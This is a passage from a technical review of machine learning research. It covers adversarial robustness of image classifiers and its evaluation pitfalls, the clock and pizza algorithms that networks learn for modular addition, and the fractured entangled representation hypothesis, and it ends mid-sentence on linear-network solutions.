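Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They started from random noise and altered it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90 per cent confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. When the images a network classifies as cats vary in nearly every dimension, some of them lie close to any picture of a dog, so a small change to the picture can make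 the network classify it as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets of images were more robust. Some of this correlation may come from the method, because a network that is easy to fool needs only a tiny change to the noise, and the altered images then keep most of the noise's dimensions.

### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that nearby errors should surprise nobody, given how often classifiers fail on noisy images. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and a linear classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then exactly

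d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, d is 0.23. A typical noisy copy lies much farther away, at 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, because the noise spreads over 3,072 directions and only one of them leads straight to the error. If an attacker spread a change of length 0.23 evenly over the image, each value would move by about 1/255.

Neural networks are not linear, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the nearest errors that Ford and colleagues found were at roughly the distances this formula predicts. For images that are already noisy, a theorem gives a similar result without assuming linearity. For any classifier that gets 1 per cent of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

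On this view, average loss misses the problem because it is measured over too narrow a distribution, and including noisy images would reveal much of it. The formula also shows the limits of this remedy. In the linear example, the nearest error is at a distance of 1.62, and an attacker who can change each value by 8/255 can move the image by up to 1.74. Noise with σ = 0.1 would almost never reach the error, so average loss on noisy images would not reveal it. Noise would need σ = 0.7 to produce an error rate of 1 per cent, and that would overwhelm an image whose values lie between 0 and 1.

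Ford and colleagues also used a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and pixelation, at five levels of severity. Both adversarial training and training on noisy images raised the average score. But under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was only 55.3 per cent accurate, compared with 85.7 per cent for the ordinary one. An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted small attacks but was no better than an ordinary one on noisy images. Because of these exceptions, testing a network on one kind of altered image cannot replace testing it on the others.

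Saving test images as compressed files can reduce a classifier's accuracy, even though the compression isn't designed to fool it. An ImageNet classifier trained on noisy images was 57 per cent accurate under the strongest noise in the benchmark, but only 10 per cent accurate when the noisy images had been compressed.

### Weak attacks and false robustness

Researchers measure robust accuracy by attacking each test image and counting those that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might cause more misclassifications, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

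The linear classifier shows how an attack can fail on a network that is easy to fool. Multiplying all its weights by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, and the same change of 8/255 still fools it. But the cat's score is now 900, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1/(1 + e⁹⁰⁰), which a computer rounds to zero. With a gradient of zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, so the classifier looks robust. Researchers call this gradient masking.

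Training can produce masking by accident. Multi-step attacks increase the computation needed for training about tenfold, so many researchers train against a single-step attack instead. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved copies of a network trained this way every 100 batches. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. Accuracy under a weak three-step attack also rose, to 86 per cent.

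Pan then interpolated from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the weights after the collapse. The training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its usual level along the whole line, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. The training loss was meant to approximate the worst-case loss, but it relied on the single-step attack, which no longer worked. Pan proposes checking robustness with a stronger attack after each pass through the data and returning to the averaged weights if robustness drops.

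The standard test suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks, three of which use the network's gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with one fast method scored 51.31 per cent under PGD with 50 steps but 42.43 per cent under AutoAttack.

Several simpler checks can expose a false result. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) suggests trying a stronger attack, which should not greatly reduce accuracy if the network is robust. Another check is to let the attacker change every pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, which can turn any image a uniform grey and should make accuracy collapse. Mądry and colleagues used this reasoning to question an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70 per cent at a limit of 0.7. Ford and colleagues tested several defences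 that relied on masking and found that none improved accuracy on images with random noise. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, compares attacks that can use the network's internals with attacks that cannot, and checks for a large difference in their results.

AutoAttack can also overestimate how robust a defence is. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) cites earlier reports of this, and describes networks that kept 80 to 90 per cent accuracy under ordinary PGD although an attacker could break them completely. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, and records the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated.

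### The best results in 2025 and 2026

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 75 per cent in July 2026, according to leaderboard figures that Bunzel (2026) collected in *VanillaBench*. The newest network on the leaderboard was from 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues came close to the record with a vision transformer in their 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

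| Network | Images and limit | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard's most robust | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| Leaderboard's most robust | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| Leaderboard's most robust | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 |

An attacker can therefore make the two CIFAR-10 networks misclassify about a fifth of all test images that they would otherwise get right. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5 per cent on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91 per cent on ImageNet.

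The leading networks use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that modifies a network's internal features after training. In tests on a smaller network, an attack designed against the method lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD did, though the method still clearly helped. The leaderboard figures may therefore be somewhat too high.

Perfect robustness is not a realistic target for this test. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that had fooled their best network. They estimated from this small study that people would correctly classify about 90 per cent of attacked images, because roughly a tenth no longer looked like their original class. They also used networks of different sizes to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, and that reaching human performance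 with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations.

One of the vision transformers that Wu and colleagues trained scored 94.92 per cent on unaltered images and 72.52 per cent under AutoAttack. An ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested scored nearly the same on unaltered images, 94.78 per cent, but 0 under AutoAttack. Accuracy on unaltered images therefore does not show which of the two is robust.

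A robust network and an ordinary one may differ more in loss than in accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks typically give correct answers with 60 to 70 per cent confidence, while ordinary networks are often at least 95 per cent confident. A correct answer at 65 per cent confidence has a loss of 0.43 nats, compared with 0.05 at 95 per cent. Someone choosing between two equally accurate networks by their loss on unaltered images could therefore pick the fragile one. Multiplying the robust network's scores by a constant would remove some of the difference in loss without changing its answers.

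### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images, and Bunzel describes a long dispute over why. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off is inherent, while Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile robustness and accuracy.

Whether robustness reduces a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images depends on the features available. Suppose feature A gives the right answer for 90 per cent of images and an attacker cannot change it, while feature B is right for 99 per cent but an attacker can always reverse it. A classifier that uses B is 99 per cent accurate on unaltered images and always wrong under attack. One that uses A is 90 per cent accurate in both cases, so choosing the robust classifier lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 9 percentage points. If A were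 also right for 99 per cent of images, there would be no loss of accuracy, but ordinary training would still not favour A over B.

Ilyas and colleagues describe one kind of artificial data for which the most accurate classifier is not robust, and another for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but only adversarial training produces it. The theoretical question for real photographs is therefore how well robust features alone can predict the labels.

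People classify photographs accurately and are hard to fool with small changes, which suggests that robust features can predict very well. Experiments by Wu and colleagues also suggest that much of the accuracy classifiers now lose when they are made robust is due to too little training data. When they trained a vision transformer only on the original CIFAR-10 images, it scored 77.2 per cent on unaltered images and 56.9 per cent on images altered by a 40-step PGD attack. When 90 per cent of the training images came from an image generator, the scores rose to 94.4 and 73.8 per cent. Larger networks and longer training also raised both scores.

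The training loss that Wu and colleagues used includes a setting for how much weight robustness receives. With the network and data fixed, raising this setting from 2 to 3 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.21 to 94.35 per cent and raised robust accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points. Raising it above 3 lowered both.

Bunzel also found a loss of accuracy across published networks. Robust networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same design, at the limits in the table. These averages include old networks, and the ordinary networks' accuracies come from separate publications with their own training methods, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. A direct test would train both kinds of network on the same generated images for the same length of time.

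## Modular addition learned by two different methods

Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with perfect accuracy on this task can still use two different algorithms. Unlike ordinary and robust image classifiers, which give different answers on altered images, these networks have no untested inputs on which their answers could differ. Researchers have since argued that the two methods are versions of a single algorithm.

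### Numbers on a circle

Addition modulo 59 keeps the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 11 is 51, but 40 + 30 is 11. A network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and scores each of the 59 possible answers. Its answer is the number with the highest score. Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers on 80 per cent of the pairs and kept only the runs that got all the other pairs right. They matched the networks on accuracy rather than loss.

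The network starts with a learned vector for each number, called its embedding. To the network the 59 numbers are only arbitrary symbols, but in many trained networks the embeddings lie on circles. In two suitably chosen dimensions, the number a has the position

(cos θₐ, sin θₐ), where θₐ = 2πka/59

The frequency k is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle. With k = 1, they run 0, 1, 2 and so on. With k = 2, adding 1 moves twice as far around the circle, so the order becomes 0, 30, 1, 31, 2 and so on. Most networks use several circles with different frequencies.

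A circle suits the task because 59 equal steps around it lead back to the start, so adding numbers modulo 59 is the same as adding angles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular embeddings as a consistent finding across studies of modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can produce them. A neuron's random initial weights are a mixture of waves of every frequency. In a simplified network with small initial weights, each wave grows separately, and the one that starts largest and best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights soon outgrows the rest. The random seed, which sets the initial weights, therefore determines which frequencies a network uses.

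Networks trained on modular addition do not always represent the numbers as a circle. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team did not work out how those networks add. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron on the task need not produce a single frequency.

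### The clock

Nanda and colleagues had already described the first algorithm in earlier work on a similar transformer. It adds angles in the way that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock:

1. Place a and b on the circle, at angles θₐ and θ_b.
2. Multiply their coordinates to find the point at the summed angle:
   cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b
   sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b
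3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

The second step needs multiplication, which most parts of a network do badly because they only add up weighted inputs. The exception is attention, the part of a transformer that computes from the inputs how much weight each input's vector should get, then multiplies the vectors by those weights.

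### The pizza

If attention always gives both inputs the same fixed weight, it can only add their vectors. Zhong and colleagues found that networks of this kind use another method:

1. Place a and b on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint is
   cos(πk(a − b)/59) × (cos ½(θₐ + θ_b), sin ½(θₐ + θ_b))
3. Double the angle of the midpoint, which gives
   |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × (cos(θₐ + θ_b), sin(θₐ + θ_b))
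4. Give each possible answer c the score |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c).

The midpoint lies inside the circle, either in the direction halfway between the two angles or directly opposite. Doubling the midpoint's angle removes this ambiguity, because 40 and 220 degrees become 80 and 440 degrees, which are the same direction. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices like a pizza.

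The method works poorly when the factor |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| is small. This happens when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine. In 40 + 11 = 51, for example, a − b = 29. For this sum, the table shows how far the highest-scoring wrong answers fall below the correct one when the network uses only the k = 1 circle, only the k = 2 circle, or both.

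| Circles | Factor | Closest wrong answers | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.027 | 50 and 52 | 0.00015 |
| k = 2 | 0.999 | 21 and 22 | 0.0057 |
| Both | 0.027 and 0.999 | 50 and 52 | 0.023 |

At k = 1 the numbers 40 and 11 are almost opposite each other on the circle, but at k = 2 they are neighbours. The second circle's factor is close to zero for other pairs. When a − b = 15, it is 0.027, while the first circle's is 0.70. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies to give the correct answer for every pair.

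Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by removing circles from a trained network's embeddings. With one circle left, a pizza network was 32.8 per cent accurate, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it was 91.4 per cent accurate, while a clock network was 100 per cent accurate.

### Two tests and a gradual switch

Zhong and colleagues devised two measurements to classify networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetry, compares the gradients of a score with respect to the two numbers' embeddings. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two gradients are identical, because a small change to either embedding has the same effect. Multiplication breaks this symmetry. For example, at x = 2 and y = 5, the slope of x × y is 5 with respect to x and 2 with respect to y. Gradient symmetry is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients,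 which is 1 for an ideal pizza. For an ideal clock with one circle, the similarity is cos(2πk(a − b)/59), which averages to zero over all pairs.

The second measurement, distance irrelevance, measures how little the score of the right answer depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all 59 differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In an ideal pizza, pairs with the same difference have the same score, so the result is zero. A value near 1 means that a − b explains almost none of the variation in the score.

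| Measure | Constant attention (pizza) | Learned attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

As a further check, the researchers isolated single circles in the pizza network and tested how well each formula fit its scores. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

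To find out what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Among one-layer transformers of width 128 with circular embeddings, those with low α mostly used the pizza method and those with high α mostly used the clock method. The change between them was sharp, and it came at a higher α in wider networks. The researchers attribute this shift to extra width making the ordinary layers more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. Degeneracy, meaning how much of the nearby weight space has almost the same loss, may also lead training to favour one solution.

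A network's architecture does not fully determine which method it learns. After several attempts, the team found a transformer of width 1,024 with fully learned attention that used the pizza method. Some networks also scored between the two types, possibly because some of their circles work as clocks and others as pizzas.

### How the middle layer doubles the angle

To show that the pizza network doubles the angle, Zhong and colleagues had mainly checked its outputs on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained how the weights perform the doubling. It happens in the middle layer, which consists of 512 ReLU neurons between attention and the output.

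Almost every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has a preferred direction φ. If the midpoint lies in direction s, the neuron's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(s − φ)), so it is most active when s = φ. Its outgoing weights change the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(θ_c − 2φ). A neuron with a preferred direction of 40 degrees therefore raises the scores of answers whose angle θ_c is near 80 degrees.

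Four neurons are enough to roughly approximate cos 2s. Suppose they prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Doubling those angles gives 0, 180, 0 and 180, so the first and third neurons contribute positively along the 0-degree axis and the other two contribute negatively. Their total along that axis is |cos s| − |sin s|. At s = 20 degrees it is 0.60, compared with an exact value of 0.77. Four more neurons, halfway between these, approximate the other coordinate, sin 2s.

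With more neurons the approximation improves. Yip and colleagues compare it to estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. For infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum becomes the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) cos(θ_c − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − θ_c)

over all directions φ. Since 2s is θₐ + θ_b, this is the score the algorithm needs, apart from the factor that depends on a − b. In the main network they studied, the actual sums differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. They also derived a limit on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. The limit was much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent.

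The explanation fits most networks. Of 151 networks trained with different seeds, 100 had the same main frequency in the incoming and outgoing weights of every neuron. In those 100, the error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies used.

An experiment by He and colleagues supports the same mechanism. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. If the preferred directions are evenly spread, the contributions from x cancel across neurons, and only |x| can double the angle. The researchers trained a network to add modulo 23, then replaced its ReLU with other functions without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |x| or x², but fell to about 4 per cent, the level of guessing, with x or x³.

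Yip and colleagues also found that a pizza network's scores can look like a clock's. In their main network, which had constant attention, the clock formula fitted the scores better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This response adds a term proportional to

−cos(2πk(a − b)/59) × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

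which is most helpful where the pizza's own signal vanishes. If the extra term has half the strength of the main one, the combined factor stays between 0.5 and 0.75, instead of ranging from 0 to 1. Zhong and colleagues had noticed companion circles at twice the main frequency but thought they mattered little in the finished network. Their isolation of single circles would have removed these companions, which may be why the pizza formula fitted so well. A test based on a network's outputs can therefore mistake a pizza for a clock.

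### One abstract algorithm

In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all follow one template, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The Chinese remainder theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. This works because 91 is 7 × 13, but 59 is prime and can't be factored into smaller numbers.

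McCracken and colleagues propose that networks can use something similar, because a neuron with frequency k is active for a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. On the circle with k = 2, the numbers nearest to 10 are 39 and 40, followed by 9 and 11. Such a group approximates a set of numbers that share a remainder. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers in a different way, and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

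Much of their evidence comes from replacing parts of networks with simple formulas. They modelled each first-layer neuron's input to its ReLU as the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. In most of the training settings they tried, networks kept 100 per cent accuracy when these fitted waves replaced the actual values. In the later layers of transformers, they also had to include waves in a + b.

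The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random and each contributes fully to the scores, the paper's formula implies that four are enough for modulus 59 to give at least a one-half probability that the right answer leads every wrong one by at least 10 per cent of the maximum score. Most of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained used three to five. The required number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. When the modulus was 66, which can be factored, networks of all designs tended to use frequencies that match true remainders.

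This is good evidence for a shared template, but the template is broad. The paper compares it to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections. Programmers can write that search with different data structures, and it then compiles to different machine code. Clock and pizza circuits may still compute their features in very different ways, according to the paper. A network that multiplies and one that averages can both fit the template.

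### One map from a torus to a circle

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues also dispute the difference between the circuits. They start from the fact that a pair of numbers can be represented as a pair of angles. All such pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one angle running around the ring and the other around the tube. The answer is a single angle, so addition modulo 59 maps a torus to a circle. They hypothesize that networks of every design they studied approximate this same map but pass through different intermediate shapes.

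Each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, and they proved that the shape in the first layer depends on where these two waves peak. The inputs to a group of neurons form the pizza's disc of midpoints if the two waves peak at the same number in every neuron, and the full torus if the peaks are unrelated. Under these conditions, the clock's circle of summed angles can't appear in the first layer.

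To find out which case occurs, the researchers trained hundreds of networks and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most. With both constant and learned attention, these pairs were concentrated where a equals b, which implies a disc. The distributions of pairs for the two kinds of attention differed by 0.02 to 0.03 on a measure that is zero for identical distributions. Both differed by 0.17 to 0.21 from the distribution for a design that keeps the two embeddings side by side, and the neurons in that design formed a torus.

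They also counted the holes in each shape. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two separate loops around an enclosed space. By this count, most first layers with either kind of attention contained discs, and deeper layers contained discs or circles. In the group of neurons examined from the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the shape was a disc. If attention had already added the angles, as the clock algorithm requires, the shape should have been a circle.

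Some of the paper's measurements suggest that networks with the two kinds of attention are not completely equivalent. Gradient symmetry still separated them clearly, with a distance of 0.77 on the same scale, although the ranges overlapped. Distance irrelevance separated them much less, at 0.21. The researchers conclude that the two are very close by every measure, which doesn't fit the figure for gradient symmetry. They also found that some first-layer neurons in networks with learned attention contain a wave in a + b, and they describe attention as a weak non-linear layer. These networks therefore seem to do a little of the clock's multiplication, but mostly on top of a disc.

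### Levels of description

Whether clock and pizza networks have learned the same solution depends on what one compares:

| Level of description | Networks with constant and learned attention |
|---|---|
| Answers to all 3,481 questions | The same |
| Abstract algorithm | The same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of the first-layer representation | Usually a disc in both |
| Response to small changes in each embedding | Different on average, with overlap |
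| Frequencies used | Different from seed to seed |

At the most abstract level of description, every perfect network has the same solution, which leaves nothing to explain. Hardly any two networks share a solution at the most detailed level, so no finding about one would carry over to another. A claim that two networks share a solution is therefore informative only if it specifies the level, and the right level depends on what someone plans to do with the networks. Someone who removes a circle from the embeddings needs to know whether the rest depends on a − b, but someone who only wants to predict the answers does not.

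Networks that use the same algorithm can also differ in ways that matter for pruning and retraining. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer to add modulo 31. They trained some in the ordinary way with the optimiser Adam. For others, they rescaled the gradients at every step so that each neuron's gradient had the same length. The two groups' training losses were within a few per cent of each other, and checks showed the same wave-based algorithm in both.

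The groups differed in how many neurons contributed substantially to the output. The researchers measured this with an effective number of neurons, (Σaⱼ)²/Σaⱼ², where aⱼ is the length of neuron j's outgoing weight vector. If two of four neurons have length 1 and the others have length 0, the result is 2.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Equalised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of neurons | 154 | 254 |
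| Most harmful neurons removed before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Passes through the data to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |

A new network learned subtraction in 1,410 passes, so earlier training on addition helped only the ordinary networks. About two thirds of their advantage over the equalised networks came from neurons that were nearly unused after the addition training.

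Test accuracy was 99.8 per cent with ordinary training and 97.6 per cent with equalised gradients, so these networks probably differed in expected loss too. Sager and colleagues removed the difference in accuracy by using 2,048 neurons, which brought both groups to 99.8 per cent. They then deleted the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights until accuracy fell to 95 per cent. To maintain 95 per cent accuracy, the ordinary networks needed 143 neurons on average and the equalised ones needed 1,692.

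## Image-generating networks with the same output and different internal structure

A network that draws a single picture, like a modular-addition network, has few enough inputs for researchers to check its output on all of them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of such networks. One network in each pair had evolved through many rounds of human choices, and gradient descent had trained the other to reproduce its picture. The pictures looked identical, but the networks produced them in very different ways, and the internal structure of those trained by gradient descent was disordered. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models trained by gradient descent have similar hidden disorder.

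### Evolved networks and trained copies

Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant as inputs, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Each hidden neuron also has an activation at every pixel, so researchers can display its activations as an image.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and selected one or more. The program then randomly changed the weights of the networks that generated them, sometimes added neurons or connections, and showed the user the new pictures. Other users could continue from any published picture. The site set no target, and many pictures descended from ones that looked nothing like them.

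Kumar and colleagues chose evolved networks that generate images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They converted each network's irregular wiring into ordinary layers that perform exactly the same computation. They then gave the layered network new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels of the evolved network's image. The evolved network has zero error because its output is the target, and the trained copy's error is very small.

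The evolved skull network builds its picture from only 24 distinct activity patterns. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained copy has many more patterns, most of them irregular, and the image becomes symmetric only in the final output.

### Single-weight sweeps

To see what each weight does, the researchers swept it through a range of values while keeping the others fixed, and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture. For example, a weight that changed the size of the apple also changed its stem. The researchers selected which sweeps to print, but also published the rest.

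A representation is called fractured if it splits the information behind one concept into disconnected pieces. For example, suppose a picture's brightness should equal |x|, where x is the horizontal position measured from the center. One network computes |x| in a single neuron with an outgoing weight of 1. Another uses one ReLU neuron for each side of the picture, both with outgoing weights of 1. The two networks produce identical pictures, but the second network's representation is fractured, so raising one of its outgoing weights to 1.5 brightens only one side. Raising the first network's outgoing weight to 1.5 brightens both sides.

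A representation is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another. Let E be a pattern that draws the eyes and M one that draws the mouth, and let the picture be E + M. A network could produce the same picture from the mixed patterns P = 0.6E + 0.8M and Q = 0.8E − 0.6M, because 1.4P + 0.2Q = E + M. Raising the weight on Q from 0.2 to 0.7 changes the picture to 1.4E + 0.7M, which brightens the eyes and dims the mouth.

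In this example, rotating P and Q recovers the separate eyes and mouth, so a rotation might also make the trained skull network look orderly. Kumar and colleagues checked this in two ways. They re-expressed each layer's activity along the directions in which it varied most, which made the patterns only slightly more orderly. They also moved groups of weights together in random directions. Rotating a random direction gives another random direction, so these changes should have affected both networks similarly if they differed only by a rotation. But the evolved network's picture still changed sensibly, while the trained network's still became distorted. This is good evidence against a simple rotation, though a more complicated rearrangement might still reveal some order. Networks trained with only ReLU neurons also developed irregular patterns.

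### The argument about large models

The fractured entangled representation hypothesis proposes that training a network towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce both faults. Kumar and colleagues argue that this could harm large models in three ways:

- **Generalization.** A model with little data on a subject has to apply principles from elsewhere. It may fail to do so if it has learned each principle separately for different contexts.
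- **Creativity.** Inventing a variation requires changing one feature while preserving others, as when a face changes expression but stays symmetric.
- **Further learning.** If a model does arithmetic separately for physics and for calculus, learning a better method in one subject will not improve the other.

"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning: The Fractured Entangled Representation Hypothesis" suggests that the order of learning affects a network's internal structure. Symmetry appeared early in the skull image's ancestry, before anything resembled a face, and later features built on it. A language model encounters arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it learns a general method.

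Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence.

These are output errors, and the trained skull has almost none. They show uneven generalization, which can have other causes. For instance, replacing words can conflict with keeping a sentence grammatical, a problem that doesn't arise with numbers. Research on models' internal computation is more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello that learned many narrow rules for particular positions. But gradient descent also produced the regular circular representations in the modular-addition networks.

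The hypothesis therefore rests on a clear difference in three pairs of tiny networks and indirect evidence from large ones. Nobody has compared two large models with the same outputs, one orderly inside and one fractured. This report's closest evidence that representation affects later learning comes from the 278 transformers, where copying a better representation improved generalization.

### Wiring, selection and regularization

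The evolved and trained networks differ in several ways at once. Picbreeder started with small networks and let them grow, changed their weights at random, and had no target. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target matters, whatever the algorithm. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces Picbreeder's users with vision-language models, which choose the parents of each generation. Sweeping the weights of the resulting networks could show whether orderly structure requires human choices.

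*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of wiring by keeping an evolved network's connections, resetting its weights and training it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, the network's neurons developed partly symmetric patterns.

They also developed a method for finding such wiring. Starting from a trained network, they looked for pairs of neurons in the same layer with nearly identical activity, removed one of each pair, retrained the rest and repeated. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining patterns became more regular.

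The score is the share of nonzero weights that can each be changed slightly with the picture still showing the same object, as judged by a vision-language model. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures, while the new method scored at least 0.05 with the same number of weights. The choice of connections therefore mattered more than their number. Better optimisers raised the new method's scores. Using more or fewer layers than the best depth for each picture lowered the score.

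This score measures structure only roughly, because a weight with almost no effect on the image passes as easily as one that opens the mouth. The better optimisers scored higher but also reached lower training loss, so the scores were not compared at equal loss.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley from Kumar's team, later tried to produce orderly structure without evolution in *Are UFOs Real?*. They added a second network that compresses the first one's activity into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error is added to the first network's loss, which favours simple, regular patterns. Some butterfly networks trained this way had much more symmetric neurons, but the result depended on the seed. The successful networks also drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately, so their loss was slightly higher than with ordinary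 training.

The same method sped up generalization in transformers learning division modulo 97. These transformers memorize their training problems early but learn to solve new ones much later. With weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small, the median run needed 98,000 steps to generalize. Adding the reconstruction loss to the attention weights reduced the median to 8,000 steps.

The second network may not have needed to learn what regular activity looks like. In a version that compressed the activity of a whole layer at once, a second network with fixed random weights reduced the median to 41,000 steps, compared with 31,000 for one that learned. Limiting activity to a few dimensions may therefore account for much of the gain in that version.

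Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on large language models is mixed. Other researchers have found smooth, regular representations of counting and the days of the week. But in one study, GPT-5's success at following instructions fell by 18.3 per cent when researchers changed prompts without changing their meaning.

### Four families of solutions in a linear network

In a network simple enough for exact mathematics, it is possible to describe every solution with the same training error. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks, whose output for an input x is W₂W₁x. They identified four families of solutions, all with the minimum training error:

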